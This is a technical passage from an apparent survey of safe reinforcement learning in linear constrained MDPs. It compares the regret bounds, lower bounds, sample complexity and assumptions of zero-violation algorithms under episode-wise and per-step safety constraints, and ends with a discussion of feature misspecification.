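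For example, suppose an action leads to a state where one policy has a utility of 0.2 and another a utility of 1, and the bonus for the action is 0.8. The agent estimates future utility pessimistically by subtracting the bonus and clipping negative results to 0. The estimates for the two policies are 0 (clipped from 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6) and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, which average 0.1. An even mixture of the policies has a utility of 0.6 in that state, so its estimate is 0 (clipped from 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2). A mixture can therefore have a lower estimate than the average of its parts' estimates, and there may be no policy that both passes the test and achieves the best Lagrangian value.

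Kitamura and colleagues avoid duality for the clipped problem. They need only two facts about the search: a high enough Y gives a policy that passes, and the search can find a policy whose pessimistic utility is just above b.

The first is easiest to see with exact values. The softmax policy maximises reward plus Y times utility plus an entropy term. As a function of Y, this maximum is the largest of many straight lines, one for each policy, so it is convex. Its slope is the utility of the maximising policy, so that utility never falls as Y rises. This can fail for the clipped estimates, so the proof bounds them above and below by exact values of slightly different problems. It shows that the highest Y always passes once $p_k(\pi^{\text{sf}})\le\xi/2$.

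Bisection works even if the estimated utility does not rise steadily with Y. It keeps a failing Y at the lower end of the interval and a passing one at the upper end, and the estimate must cross b somewhere between them because the softmax changes continuously with Y. The interval has to become extremely short, because a change in Y can change the estimate by up to about $(KH)^H$ times as much. But each trial halves the interval, so bisection needs only about H log₂(KH) trials. For 1,000 episodes of 10 steps, this is about 130 trials per episode, ignoring constants, whereas the running time of Ghosh and colleagues' 2024 method is exponential in H.

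### How often the agent needs the safe policy

Deploying the safe policy is safe but may earn little, so the agent should not do it for long. By the first fact above, it deploys the safe policy only while $p_k(\pi^{\text{sf}})$ is greater than ξ/2. Each deployment also produces data about the states that the safe policy visits. By the elliptical potential lemma, the squares of $p_k$ for the deployed policies add up to at most order d³H⁴ over the whole run, up to logarithms. Every deployment of the safe policy uses up at least ξ²/4 of this total, so their number is at most of order

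$$\frac{d^3H^4}{\xi^2}\,\log\frac{KH}{\delta},$$

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. The count grows only logarithmically with K, but it can still be large. For d = H = 10 and ξ = 0.5, it is 40 million even without the logarithm and the constants.

The regret proof uses the same count for all episodes in which $p_k(\pi^{\text{sf}})$ exceeds ξ/2. This leaves a gap, because the search can also succeed in such an episode. The agent then deploys a softmax policy, which is safe but isn't covered by the count or the mixture argument. Kitamura and colleagues avoid this problem in their one-step version of the algorithm by testing the safe policy's uncertainty directly. A similar test would probably work here too, but it might require more deployments, since the agent has to estimate this uncertainty when episodes have several steps.

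### Three terms in the regret

The theorem for OPSE-LCMDP gives

$$\text{Regret}(K)=\tilde O\Big(\sqrt{d^3H^4K}+\frac{d^3H^4}{\xi^2}+\frac{\sqrt{d^5H^8K}}{\xi}\Big).$$

The first term is the regret of LSVI-UCB without a constraint, and the second is the regret from deploying the safe policy. The second term should have H⁵ instead of H⁴, because each deployment can add up to H to the regret and the number of deployments is of order d³H⁴/ξ².

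The third term comes from pessimism and is larger than the first by a factor of dH²/ξ. The size of the extra bonus contributes a factor of H/ξ. The remaining factor of dH comes from the error in estimating how much of this bonus the agent will collect later in the episode.

For d = H = 10 and ξ = 0.5, the third term is about 6.3 million times √K. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound falls below HK only after about 4 × 10¹¹ episodes. For the 2022 algorithm of Ghosh and colleagues, which bounds only the cumulative violation, the corresponding figure is about 130,000 episodes. Removing the factor 1/ξ would reduce 4 × 10¹¹ only to 10¹¹, so for a moderate margin the powers of d and H matter much more. Kitamura and colleagues suggest that these powers may be reducible, since variance-based bonuses have partly solved a similar problem in finite CMDPs.

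### Experiments with OPSE-LCMDP

Kitamura and colleagues ran the algorithm on three kinds of small problem, all with episodes of 4 steps, and averaged the results over 10 random seeds.

| Problem | States and actions | Threshold b | Methods compared with OPSE-LCMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random finite CMDP | 5 states, 3 actions | 60% of the highest possible utility | DOPE, the 2024 algorithm, uniform policy |
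| Media streaming | 6 buffer levels, 2 actions | 60% of the highest possible utility | DOPE, the 2024 algorithm, uniform policy |
| Random linear CMDP | 100 states, 3 actions, d = 5 | 68% of the highest possible utility | The 2024 algorithm, uniform policy |

In the streaming problem, a wireless station sends packets to a device using either a fast or a slow service. The reward is 1 whenever the device has at least two packets in its buffer, and the utility is 1 whenever the station chooses the slow service. The constraint therefore requires the station to choose the slow service in 2.4 of the 4 steps on average.

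OPSE-LCMDP had no violations in any of the three problems, and its regret grew sublinearly. The 2024 algorithm of Ghosh and colleagues also had sublinear regret, but its hard violation kept growing. DOPE had no violations and sublinear regret on the two problems where it ran. OPSE-LCMDP used the safe policy mainly early on and stopped using it after about 10,000 episodes.

Kitamura and colleagues implemented the 2024 algorithm for comparison by removing the safe policy and the extra bonus from their own code and making the utility estimate optimistic instead of pessimistic. The difference in violations therefore comes from these changes, not from unrelated details.

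The experiments provide less evidence about the theorem. The two finite problems used bonus constants of 1 or 2, while the theorem requires constants of order dH. With one feature per state-action pair, dH is 60 in the five-state problem. Such small bonuses do not guarantee that the pessimistic estimates lie below the true utilities. The softmax sharpness α was fixed at 10, while in the theorem it grows like √K. The largest problem has only 100 states.

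### Can the factor 1/ξ be removed?

According to Kitamura and colleagues, every existing algorithm with zero violation has regret of order √K/ξ, and it is an open question whether √K alone is possible. Stradi and colleagues prove that any algorithm whose violation grows more slowly than √K has regret of at least order √K/γ, which seems to rule out √K alone.

The lower bound is for CMDPs with finitely many states, which is harmless because a finite CMDP is a special case of a linear one. But it also assumes that an adversary can change the rewards between episodes, whereas the rewards in OPSE-LCMDP are fixed. In addition, it depends on the largest margin γ, not on the margin ξ of the known policy.

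The mismatch in rewards does not matter. Zuo and Stradi outline a proof with two worlds in which a tempting action is either exactly at the threshold or slightly on the wrong side of it. The same idea works for a delivery robot with fixed, known rewards. Let the threshold be 1.5, and suppose a slow start leaves the battery low on 40% of mornings. The slow start then has a utility of 1.6, so ξ = γ = 0.1. In one world, a fast start leaves the battery low on exactly 50% of mornings, so always starting fast is just safe and earns the most. In the other, a fast start leaves it low on 50.25% of mornings, so the robot must start slow with probability at least 2.4% to make up the shortfall.

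After 10,000 mornings, the observed share of low batteries has a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points, twice the difference between the worlds. The robot cannot reliably tell them apart, so to be safe in the second world it must usually start slow on at least 2.4% of mornings in the first world too. Each of those slow starts loses 0.52, for a total loss of about 127. If the slow start's margin were 0.01, the required share would rise to 20% and the loss to about 1,200. In longer runs, the difference between the worlds must shrink like 1/√K to stay undetectable, so the loss grows like √K/γ.

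So no algorithm can achieve a √K bound that doesn't depend on a margin, even when rewards are fixed. At best, an algorithm can replace 1/ξ with 1/γ, which helps when the known policy is much closer to the threshold than it has to be.

Zuo and Stradi achieve this in finite CMDPs. Their algorithm, MA-OPS, first searches for a policy with a larger margin, mixing each candidate with the known policy to stay safe. When it finds a policy with a margin of at least γ/2, it runs S-OPS with that policy instead of the known one. If ξ = 0.01 and γ = 0.5, the factor in front of √K falls from about 100 to about 2, but the search takes on the order of 1/(ξγ) = 200 episodes, times factors for the size of the problem. The table compares the bounds for margins below 1, showing only K and the margins.

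| Method or result | Setting | Rewards | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | Finite | Fixed | √K/ξ + 1/ξ² |
| OPSE-LCMDP | Linear CMDP | Fixed | √K/ξ + 1/ξ² |
| S-OPS, original analysis | Finite | Adversarial | √K/ξ² |
| S-OPS, analysis of Zuo and Stradi | Finite | Adversarial | √K/ξ |
| MA-OPS | Finite | Adversarial | √K/γ + 1/(ξγ) |
| Lower bound of Zuo and Stradi | Finite | Adversarial | √K/γ + 1/(ξγ) |

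The lower bound contains the term 1/(ξγ) because an agent that starts with a small margin learns slowly. Suppose two actions both have high reward, but only one of them is safe, with a margin of γ, and the agent does not know which. To be safe either way, it can give them a combined probability of only about ξ/γ. Each try yields information of order γ², so an episode yields about ξγ on average, and the agent needs about 1/(ξγ) episodes to identify the safe action. When ξ = γ, this term becomes 1/ξ², which Kitamura and colleagues call unavoidable, citing an earlier result for one-step problems.

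MA-OPS finds its policies by linear programming over all states, so it does not carry over directly to large linear CMDPs.

### What strict feasibility costs in samples

A related question is how many episodes an agent needs to find one good policy, whatever happens while it learns. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, distinguish two versions for finite CMDPs. Under relaxed feasibility, the final policy may lose up to ε in reward and fall short of the threshold by up to ε. Under strict feasibility, it may lose up to ε in reward but must satisfy the constraint. Their primal-dual algorithm needs

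$$\tilde O\Big(\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\Big)\ \text{episodes for the relaxed version and}\quad \tilde O\Big(\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\gamma^2}\Big)\ \text{for the strict one.}$$

The relaxed bound equals the lower bound for MDPs without a constraint, so when small violations are allowed, the constraint adds essentially no episodes. The strict version takes H²/γ² times as many episodes, which is 400 times as many for H = 10 and γ = 0.5.

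This factor comes from tightening the threshold from b to b + Δ, as in the 2022 method of Ghosh and colleagues. Tightening can reduce the reward by up to ΔH/γ, so keeping the loss to at most ε requires Δ to be about εγ/H. The agent must then estimate the utility to within εγ/H instead of ε, and the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the allowed error.

Liu and colleagues note that their strict bound matches a lower bound for discounted CMDPs with a simulator. According to Kitamura and colleagues, Vaswani and colleagues (2022) showed that strict feasibility has a worse dependence on the horizon than the relaxed version. The factor 1/γ² also agrees with the regret bounds. If every deployed policy is safe, a policy drawn at random from the run is safe too. With regret of order √K/γ, its average loss falls to ε after about 1/(ε²γ²) episodes.

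Strict feasibility is weaker than episode-wise safety because it applies only to the policy the agent returns at the end. An agent could violate the constraint in every training episode and still return a strictly feasible policy.

### Does the argument carry over to linear mixture CMDPs?

Much of the theory for finite CMDPs should carry over to the two linear models. The robot in the two-worlds example fits a linear mixture with d = 2, where a fast start has a 40% chance of leaving the battery low under one known model and a 60% chance under the other. The lower bound of order √K/γ therefore applies to linear mixtures too. Finite CMDPs are a special case of both linear models, so OptPess-LP and DOPE already provide episode-wise safety for linear mixtures that are small finite CMDPs.

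For large state spaces, pessimistic estimates are simpler in a linear mixture CMDP because the proof needs no covering number. The comparison with a mixture of policies uses only the fact that true values are linear in the occupancy measure, which holds in any CMDP. Uncertainty is harder to handle because the bonus depends on $\phi_V(s,a)$, and so on the value function V. Deploying the safe policy therefore teaches the agent about that policy's utility, but not necessarily about another policy's utility at the same states. A proof would have to track this for the reward, the utility and the extra bonus.

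### One constraint, one starting point and a trusted policy

OPSE-LCMDP handles a single constraint. If a robot has to limit both its energy use and its noise, Y becomes a pair of weights, and raising one may make the other constraint harder to meet. Bisection no longer works because a failed test does not show which direction to search. Kitamura and colleagues leave an efficient method for several constraints to future work.

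The agent must also start every episode in the same state. If a robot starts from a different depot each morning, its uncertainty about the safe policy may be low from one depot and high from another. The bound on the number of deployments relies on measuring uncertainty from a single starting point, so it no longer holds when an adversary picks the depot.

The safe policy has to come from outside the algorithm. Stradi and colleagues argue that many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint. This is plausible for a trading program, which can stop trading, but a car on a motorway cannot safely stop in its lane. Another candidate is an existing controller with a long record of safe operation.

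The size of the margin, ξ, is easier to obtain. Kitamura and colleagues assume only for simplicity that it is known, since the agent can estimate it by deploying the safe policy. For H = 10 and a true margin of 0.5, about 2,400 episodes are enough, by Hoeffding's inequality, to confirm a margin of at least 0 with 95% confidence, even if the estimate is 0.25 too low. But the agent runs these episodes before it has confirmed the margin, so their safety depends entirely on whoever supplied the policy.

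## What if every single step must be safe?

The guarantees so far concern the expected total utility of an episode. An instantaneous constraint requires the utility $g_h(s,a)$ to reach a threshold c at every step, and whether this makes sense depends on the danger. Suppose a drone's battery holds 10 units of energy and a flight takes 10 steps. Level flight uses 0.8 units per step, and climbing over a building uses 2 units for one step. The flight uses 9.2 units, which is safe, but a limit of 1 unit per step would forbid the climb. For collisions, a constraint on the total can be too weak. If the utility is 1 at a step without a collision and 0 at a step with one, a threshold of 9 over 10 steps allows a crash in every episode.

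A per-step constraint makes planning easier. Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, point out that it turns the problem into an ordinary MDP in which the agent can choose only safe actions in each state. Backward induction works again, so the agent needs neither a dual variable nor a randomised policy. The hard part is learning which actions are safe without trying an unsafe one.

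### Using the vector of a safe action

Amani and colleagues assume a linear CMDP in which the agent knows one safe action $a_0(s)$ for each state, along with its utility. They work with costs, but if utility is one minus cost, the safe action has utility $g_0=c+\xi$ for some margin ξ > 0. This margin applies to a single step, whereas the margin of a known safe policy applies to a whole episode.

Under ordinary pessimism, no action might pass in the first episode, not even the safe one. To avoid this, the agent splits each feature vector into a part along the safe action's vector $\phi_0=\phi(s,a_0(s))$ and a part perpendicular to it:

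$$\phi(s,a)=p\,\phi_0+\phi^\perp .$$

Utility is linear in the features, so the first part contributes exactly $p\,g_0$, which the agent knows. It subtracts this known contribution from its past observations and runs a ridge regression on the perpendicular parts. It then allows an action only if

$$p\,g_0+\langle\phi^\perp,\hat\theta^\perp\rangle-C\,\|\phi^\perp\|_{(\Lambda^\perp)^{-1}}\;\ge\;c .$$

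For the safe action, p = 1 and $\phi^\perp=0$, so the left-hand side is $g_0$ and the action always passes. With high probability, every other action that passes is also safe. The agent can therefore explore from the first episode, without an initial phase limited to known safe actions. Kitamura and colleagues could not use this method for episode-wise safety because their constraint applies to a whole policy. A policy can be a nonlinear function of the state, so it has no single vector to project onto.

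Suppose a delivery robot can drive through a crowd at any speed x between 0 (a crawl) and 1 (full speed), with features (1 − x, x). The utility is its clearance from people on a scale from 0 to 1, and the threshold is 0.9. The clearance at a crawl is known to be 1, but the clearance at full speed, u, is unknown. At speed x the clearance is (1 − x) + xu, so a lower bound on u determines the highest speed that is certain to be safe.

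| Lower bound on u | Fastest speed certain to be safe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 (the true value) | 0.50 |

At speed 0.1, an error in the measured clearance becomes an error ten times as large in u, so it takes 100 measurements to estimate u as accurately as one measurement at full speed. At speed 0.2, it takes 25. Learning therefore gets faster as the safe set grows.

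If the agent doesn't know $g_0$, Amani and colleagues let it estimate the margin by playing the safe action between $16\log K/\xi^2$ and $64\log K/\xi^2$ times. For K = 10,000 and ξ = 0.5, this is about 590 to 2,360 times. But the agent must repeat this for each state and step, so the method is impractical when there are too many states to visit.

### Why intermediate actions matter

The robot can increase its speed gradually because every intermediate speed exists. Star-convexity is the general form of this property. It requires that for every available action, each point on the line from its features to $\phi_0$ belongs to some available action. If the robot could only crawl or drive at full speed, it would learn nothing about u from crawling and could never safely try full speed, even if u were 0.95. (Amani and colleagues give a similar example with two actions, but its cost limit is 2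 and costs never exceed 1, so an agent that used this range would know that both actions are safe.)

The regret proof uses the same property. Let $\phi_*$ be the features of the best safe action. Its pessimistic utility may be below the threshold, but by at most $2C\|\phi_*^\perp\|_{(\Lambda^\perp)^{-1}}$. The point $m\phi_*+(1-m)\phi_0$ passes the test if

$$m\le\frac{\xi}{\xi+2C\|\phi_*^\perp\|_{(\Lambda^\perp)^{-1}}} .$$

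This is the mixing weight from the analysis of known safe policies, where the mixture was a random choice between two policies. A random choice doesn't work under a per-step constraint because it may select the unsafe action, so the mixture must itself be an action.

Amani and colleagues also study a weaker constraint that applies only to the average utility of the random action chosen in each state. It allows the policy to choose between actions at random, so their algorithm for it does not need star-convexity, and its regret has the same order. However, a robot that tossed a coin to choose between a crawl and full speed would have a clearance of only 0.8 whenever it drove at full speed.

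Star-convexity rules out ordinary finite action sets. With a continuum of actions, finding the best one that passes the test can be intractable, even when the set of all features is convex. Amani and colleagues therefore run their experiments on action sets made of 100 line segments that all start at the safe action.

To offset the pessimism, the agent uses an exploration bonus $1+2H/\xi$ times as large as it would without a constraint. The regret bound grows by about the same factor, to order $\sqrt{d^3H^6K}/\xi$.

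In simulations with d = 5, H = 3 and 10,000 episodes, the algorithm never violated the constraint. LSVI-UCB achieved higher reward when given the constraint in advance. When it was not given the constraint and instead maximised reward minus a multiple of the cost, larger multiples reduced both violations and reward.

The randomised version ran on Frozen Lake, a grid where the agent must reach a goal without slipping into a danger square. It succeeded about as often as a method in which a teacher intervenes, although its episodes were a tenth as long. But here a "safe" policy could have a 10% chance of entering a danger square at each step. An agent that took this risk ten times in a row would have only a 35% chance of avoiding danger.

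### Action sets with gaps

Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints*, found an error in the regret proof of Amani and colleagues. The proof uses the covering number of LSVI-UCB, whose value function is a maximum over a fixed set of actions. Under instantaneous safety constraints, the set depends on the data, so two value functions can differ greatly even if their Q-functions are the same.

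Star-convexity makes it possible to repair the error. Roknilamouki and colleagues compare two value functions through a third, which combines the Q-function of one with the safe set of the other. The usual argument handles the change of Q-function. For the change of safe set, suppose the pessimistic utilities shift by at most Δ. An action that passed the safety test may now fail it, but the action a fraction ξ/(ξ + Δ) of the way from the safe action to that one still passes. The value therefore changes by at most about HΔ/ξ, apart from the effect of the bonuses.

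This requires a cover that is finer by a factor of 1/ξ, but the bonus depends on that factor only through its logarithm. For d = 10, a million episodes, a failure probability of 5% and ξ = 0.01, the bonus grows by about 11%.

They also improve the rate. Amani and colleagues use the same C, of order dH, for values and for utility. The agent observes utility directly, though, so the utility estimate needs no covering number and a constant of order √d is enough. With separate constants, the theorem of Roknilamouki and colleagues gives a regret of order

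$$\sqrt{d^3H^4K}+\frac{dH^2\sqrt K}{\xi} .$$

(In their notation the safe action has zero cost, so its margin equals the cost limit τ. Their abstract multiplies the whole first term by 1 + 1/τ, which is looser than the theorem.)

Real action sets often have gaps. A car joining a main road can let an approaching car pass or accelerate and merge first, but any speed in between causes a collision. Suppose the available speeds are 0 to 1/3 and 2/3 to 1. When the agent's limit rises past 2/3, its best speed jumps from 1/3 to 2/3. If the limit differs between states, a tiny change in the estimated safety vector moves this jump from one state to another. Roknilamouki and colleagues construct an example in which the cover needs at least one function per state. A softmax would not help, because the safe set itself jumps.

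Their algorithm for this case, NCS-LSVI, replaces star-convexity with an assumption that has two parts:

- Around the safe action's features there is a small ball of available actions, within the hyperplane that contains all features. Its radius ε is less than ξ/√d.
- If an action's utility is within ι of the threshold, the line from it towards the safe action is available up to the point where the margin reaches ι.

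Between these regions, the action set can have any shape. The vector $\theta_{g,h}$ has length at most √d, so moving a distance ε changes the utility by less than ξ. Every action in the ball is therefore safe, and the agent knows this before it collects any data.

The agent spends the first K′ episodes choosing random actions on the surface of this ball to learn about all directions in the hyperplane. After that, its estimates are accurate enough that every action with a margin above ι passes the test, even if the estimates change slightly. Only actions close to the threshold can enter or leave the safe set, and for these the second part of the assumption provides the intermediate actions required for the covering argument. The agent then continues as in the star-convex case.

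The regret has the same main terms plus HK′ for the first phase. The theorem for action sets with gaps has a further factor of H, which does not follow from the lemma behind it and is probably a mistake. Roknilamouki and colleagues summarise the length of the first phase as 1/(ε²ι²), which is 4,000 for d = 10, ξ = 0.5, ι = 0.1 and the largest possible ε. For the same values, the theorem's condition requires K′ to be at least 12.8 million. Part of the difference is a factor of d². The length of this phase also grows at least as fast as 1/ξ², because ε must be less than ξ/√d.

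In a test of NCS-LSVI on the merging car, with episodes of three steps, the car never left its lane. The algorithm's regret grew sublinearly after a first phase of 2,000 episodes. Without the other car, the action set has no gap, and the algorithm needed no first phase.

The experiment shows less about avoiding collisions than its setting suggests, because a separately trained module blocked the speeds that would cause a crash and the agent only had to learn to stay in its lane. The car's motion also doesn't satisfy the linear CMDP assumption with any finite number of features, because it is deterministic and has infinitely many possible next positions.

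### States with no safe action

If every state has a safe action, the agent can judge the safety of each step on its own. In practice, a safe action may lead to a state that has none. Suppose a robot turns into an alley that slopes down to a flight of stairs, and the slope is too steep for it to stop. The first two steps, entering the alley and going down the slope, do no harm, but at the third the robot falls down the stairs whatever it does.

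*A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) allows for such states. Its utility depends on the transition, $g_h(s,a,s')$, and an action is unsafe if any possible next state breaks the threshold, however unlikely that state is. Amani and colleagues constrain a function of the state and action. That function could be one minus the probability of an accident, so their constraint can permit a small risk.

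Shi and colleagues choose the linear mixture model because, they argue, an agent in a linear MDP can get from any state to any other, so no algorithm could avoid the unsafe states. This is not true of every linear MDP, because finite MDPs are a special case of linear MDPs, and some actions in a finite MDP may never lead to certain states.

Unsafe states conflict with star-convexity in a linear CMDP. An action halfway between two others has the average of their next-state distributions. So if full speed can take a robot to the stairs, every speed above a crawl can too, and increasing the speed gradually gives no protection.

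The LSVI-NEW algorithm relies on more prior knowledge. The agent knows which next states each action can lead to, but not their probabilities. If this list of states wrongly included a hazard, the agent might never try the best action, and if the list left out a hazard, the agent might run into it. The agent also knows a seed policy that is safe on every possible route, and the utility of one transition at each step of these routes.

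In each episode, the agent works backwards from the last step to list the safe states at each step. It allows an action only if every possible transition meets the safety threshold under a pessimistic estimate and every possible next state is on the next step's list. A state is on the list if it has at least one allowed action. In the alley example, the stairs are left off the list first. The slope leads only to the stairs, so it is left off too, and the robot may not enter the alley even though the entrance is harmless.

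This caution can keep the agent from taking the best first action because it is unsure whether a much later step is safe. The agent therefore adds three bonuses to its reward estimate, one each for uncertainty about safety at the current step, at later steps and at the first step. It also follows the seed routes for an initial phase of order √K episodes.

The regret proof requires star-convexity, and it also requires that actions with similar features have similar rewards and lead to similar futures. Without the second assumption, an agent might take a safe action very close to the best one and still end up on a much worse trajectory.

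The resulting regret bound is of order $\sqrt{d^3H^6K}/\Delta_c$, where $\Delta_c$ is the seed's smallest margin at any step minus an allowance for how much the utility can differ between the next states of one action. This allowance is the largest distance between the feature vectors of two such states, multiplied by a limit $L$ on the length of the unknown weights.

The allowance can be large. For the robot that works in one of two towns, with weights 0.75 and 0.25, a fast start has features (0.5, 1) when the battery is full and (0.5, 0) when it is low. These two feature vectors are 1 apart and L is at least 0.79, so the theorem would require a seed whose margin, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above 0.79 at every step.

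Shi and colleagues also prove that every safe algorithm has a regret of at least

$$\max\left\{\frac{dH\sqrt K}{16\sqrt2},\;\frac{H}{24\,\Delta_c^2}\right\}$$

in the worst case, once K is large enough. Leaving out the margin, the upper bound is larger by a factor of H²√d. The √d is probably avoidable, because the algorithm uses a confidence constant of order dH, while value-targeted regression needs only H√d.

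### How the margin affects regret

Shi and colleagues conclude that the dependence on the margin is necessary. But the margin appears in their lower bound only in a term that does not grow with K, whereas their upper bound multiplies √K by 1/$\Delta_c$.

A two-worlds argument like the one for episode-wise safety closes this gap for linear CMDPs with star-convex action sets. Suppose each episode has one step, the robot in the crowd earns a reward equal to its speed, and its clearance sensor has a standard error of 0.1. In one world the clearance at full speed is 0.9, the threshold, and in the other it is 0.8995. Even after 10,000 episodes at full speed, the average reading has a standard error of 0.001, twice the difference in clearance, so the robot cannot reliably tell which world it is in.

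To be safe in both worlds, the agent has to keep its speed below 0.1/0.1005, or about 0.995, which lowers its total reward in the first world by about 50. If the threshold were 0.99, leaving a margin of only 0.01, the same uncertainty would limit the speed to about 0.952 and lower the total reward by about 480. In general, the loss grows like √K/ξ.

The table compares the three papers. The last row uses d = H = 10 and a margin of 0.5, and leaves out constants and logarithms.

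| | Amani and colleagues | Roknilamouki and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Linear | Linear | Linear mixture, with known sets of possible next states |
| Action features | Star-convex | Star-convex, or a ball around the safe action and short lines near the threshold | Star-convex, with similar rewards and futures for similar features |
| Known to be safe | One action in every state | One action in every state | All routes of one seed policy |
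| States without a safe action | None | None | Allowed |
| Regret | $\sqrt{d^3H^6K}/\xi$ | $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}+dH^2\sqrt K/\xi$, plus HK′ if there are gaps | $\sqrt{d^3H^6K}/\Delta_c$ |
| Episodes until the bound is below HK | 4 × 10⁷ | 270,000 without gaps | 4 × 10⁷ |

A margin of 0.5 at each of 10 steps adds up to 5 per episode. With that margin, the bound for OPSE-LCMDP, the episode-wise method of Kitamura and colleagues, falls below HK only after about 4 × 10⁹ episodes. Per-step safety is easier to learn in theory, partly because the agent can test single actions instead of whole policies. But regret in the per-step setting is measured against a benchmark that may have a lower reward, because the best policy must satisfy the constraint at every step.

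An agent without a known safe action has to accept some violations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints: The Role of Aggressive Exploration* (2023) proposes an algorithm for this case, LSVI-AE, which explores aggressively at the start in order to be safer for most of the run. Its regret is of order √(d³H⁴K), which does not depend on the margin, and its hard violation is of order H√(dK) when costs are linear. For d = H = 10 and a million episodes, the violation bound is about 32,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The paper also proves that a violation of order √(HK) is unavoidable in this setting. Early violations may be acceptable when the constraint is a drone's power limit, but not when it is meant to prevent collisions.

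## How far can the assumptions be relaxed?

Every guarantee discussed so far, including those of zero constraint violation, assumes that the features describe the environment exactly. In practice, simulators omit details, and two state-action pairs with the same feature vector rarely behave in exactly the same way.

### When the features are slightly wrong

Suppose that even the best model the features allow can misjudge the probability of an event at the next step by up to ε. After step h the remaining utility lies between 0 and H − h, so the error at that step changes the estimated utility by at most ε(H − h). Adding up the steps gives

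$$\left|\hat V^{\pi}_{g,1}(s_1)-V^{\pi}_{g,1}(s_1)\right|\;\le\;\varepsilon\sum_{h=1}^{H}(H-h)=\frac{\varepsilon H(H-1)}{2},$$

where $\hat V$ is the utility in the model. For ε = 0.01 and H = 20, this limit is 1.9, and the highest possible utility is 20.

The true error can come close to the limit. Suppose a robot receives a utility of 1 for each step it works in a 20-step episode, and after each step it has a 1% chance of breaking down for the rest of the episode. None of the designer's simulators includes breakdowns, so every weighted average of them predicts a utility of 20. The true expected utility is 1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99¹⁹, or about 18.2. If the threshold is 19, the agent certifies the policy with a margin of 1, but the policy's expected utility is about 0.8 below the threshold in every episode. Over 10,000 episodes, the hard violation is about 7,900.

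An agent that fits its weights by regression, without forcing them to sum to one, would do better in this example. A broken robot has no future utility, so a weight of 0.99 on a single breakdown-free simulator gives the right answer. But if the chance of a breakdown is 2% on wet floors and zero on dry ones, and half of the data comes from each, the fitted weight is still about 0.99. The agent then estimates a utility of 18.2 for a policy that stays on wet floors, while the true figure is 16.6. More data in the same proportions makes the agent more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

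The bonus measures only the uncertainty due to limited data, so it does not account for this error. Early in a run, the bonus is still large enough to offset the error in the features. As it shrinks, the pessimistic test may start to pass unsafe policies, so an agent could be safe for thousands of episodes and then become unsafe. Subtracting another 1.9 from every utility estimate would prevent this in the example. But the designer would have to know ε, and the agent could deploy only policies whose estimated utility exceeds the threshold by at least 1.9, however much data it had.

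The linearity assumption can be relaxed further for rewards, because the agent only needs to rank its options correctly. In an example from *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023), two actions earn 20 and 18, and the best linear fit is wrong by 8.5. The numbers correspond to a linear model in which the first action always earns three times as much as the second. Every linear estimate therefore ranks the first action higher, so an agent that picks the action with the higher estimate has no regret. If both actions are tried equally often, least squares would estimate their rewards at 23.4 and 7.8.

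If the same numbers were utilities, the ranking would not be enough. With a threshold of 15, the agent would reject the second action even though it is safe. With a threshold of 22, it would accept the first action even though it is unsafe.

Even for reward, misspecification usually causes a loss that more learning does not remove. The regret bound in *Improved Algorithms for Misspecified Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2021) contains a term that grows like K times the misspecification. For linear mixtures, *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites only Jia et al. and Ayoub et al. as covering misspecification, and both require a bound on the error that holds everywhere. All of these results are for unconstrained MDPs, and no comparable theorem seems to exist for online learning in misspecified linear or linear mixture CMDPs.

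### When only the Q-functions are linear

The closest result comes from Tian, Yang and Szepesvári (2024), in *Confident Natural Policy Gradient for Local Planning in $q_\pi$-realizable Constrained MDPs*. They assume $q_\pi$-realisability, which means that every policy's Q-functions, for both reward and utility, are within ω of a linear function of known features φ(s,a). Linear CMDPs satisfy this with ω = 0. They assume nothing about the form of the transition probabilities. The problem is discounted instead of episodic, so H now stands for the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor.

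A CMDP that is only approximately linear also fits, but with a larger ω. If its transition probabilities are within 0.01 of a linear CMDP's and H = 20, ω can be as large as about 0.01 × 20² = 4. Linear mixture CMDPs do not fit in general, because their Q-functions are not linear in a fixed set of d features.

The agent learns in a simulator with local access. As *Confident Approximate Policy Iteration for Efficient Local Planning in $q^\pi$-realizable MDPs* (2022) explains, such a simulator can restart only from states that the agent has already encountered. The method works as follows:

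1. The agent keeps a core set of about d state-action pairs whose features point in different directions. When a simulation reaches a pair that the core set does not cover, the agent adds that pair.
2. From each pair in the core set it simulates the current policy many times and averages the total reward and the total utility.
3. It fits linear Q-functions to these averages, then updates the policy and the dual variable much as OPDOP does.

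In a linear CMDP, the expected value of the next state is linear in φ for any value estimate, even a wrong one. Under $q_\pi$-realisability, only the true Q-functions are guaranteed to be linear, so one-step regression could fail and the agent has to use totals from long simulations instead. These simulations take many queries, so the agent reuses each simulation for several policy updates and reweights the results to account for the changes in the policy.

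Misspecification of size ω grows by a factor of up to about √d in the regression. Each estimate is a weighted sum of the averages in the core set, and the absolute values of the weights can add up to about √d. In the relaxed version of the problem, where small violations are acceptable, Tian and colleagues prove that the loss in reward and the shortfall in utility are each at most of order

$$\frac{\sqrt d\,H^2}{\gamma}\,\omega+\varepsilon .$$

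Here ε is the target accuracy, as in the earlier sample bounds, and more queries can reduce it. The first term stays however many queries the agent makes. (The lemma behind the theorem gives a smaller shortfall, of order √d·Hω + ε with the usual cap on the dual variable.)

Under strict feasibility the returned policy must satisfy the constraint, and the theorem then requires

$$\omega\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon\gamma^2}{H^3(1+\sqrt d)},$$

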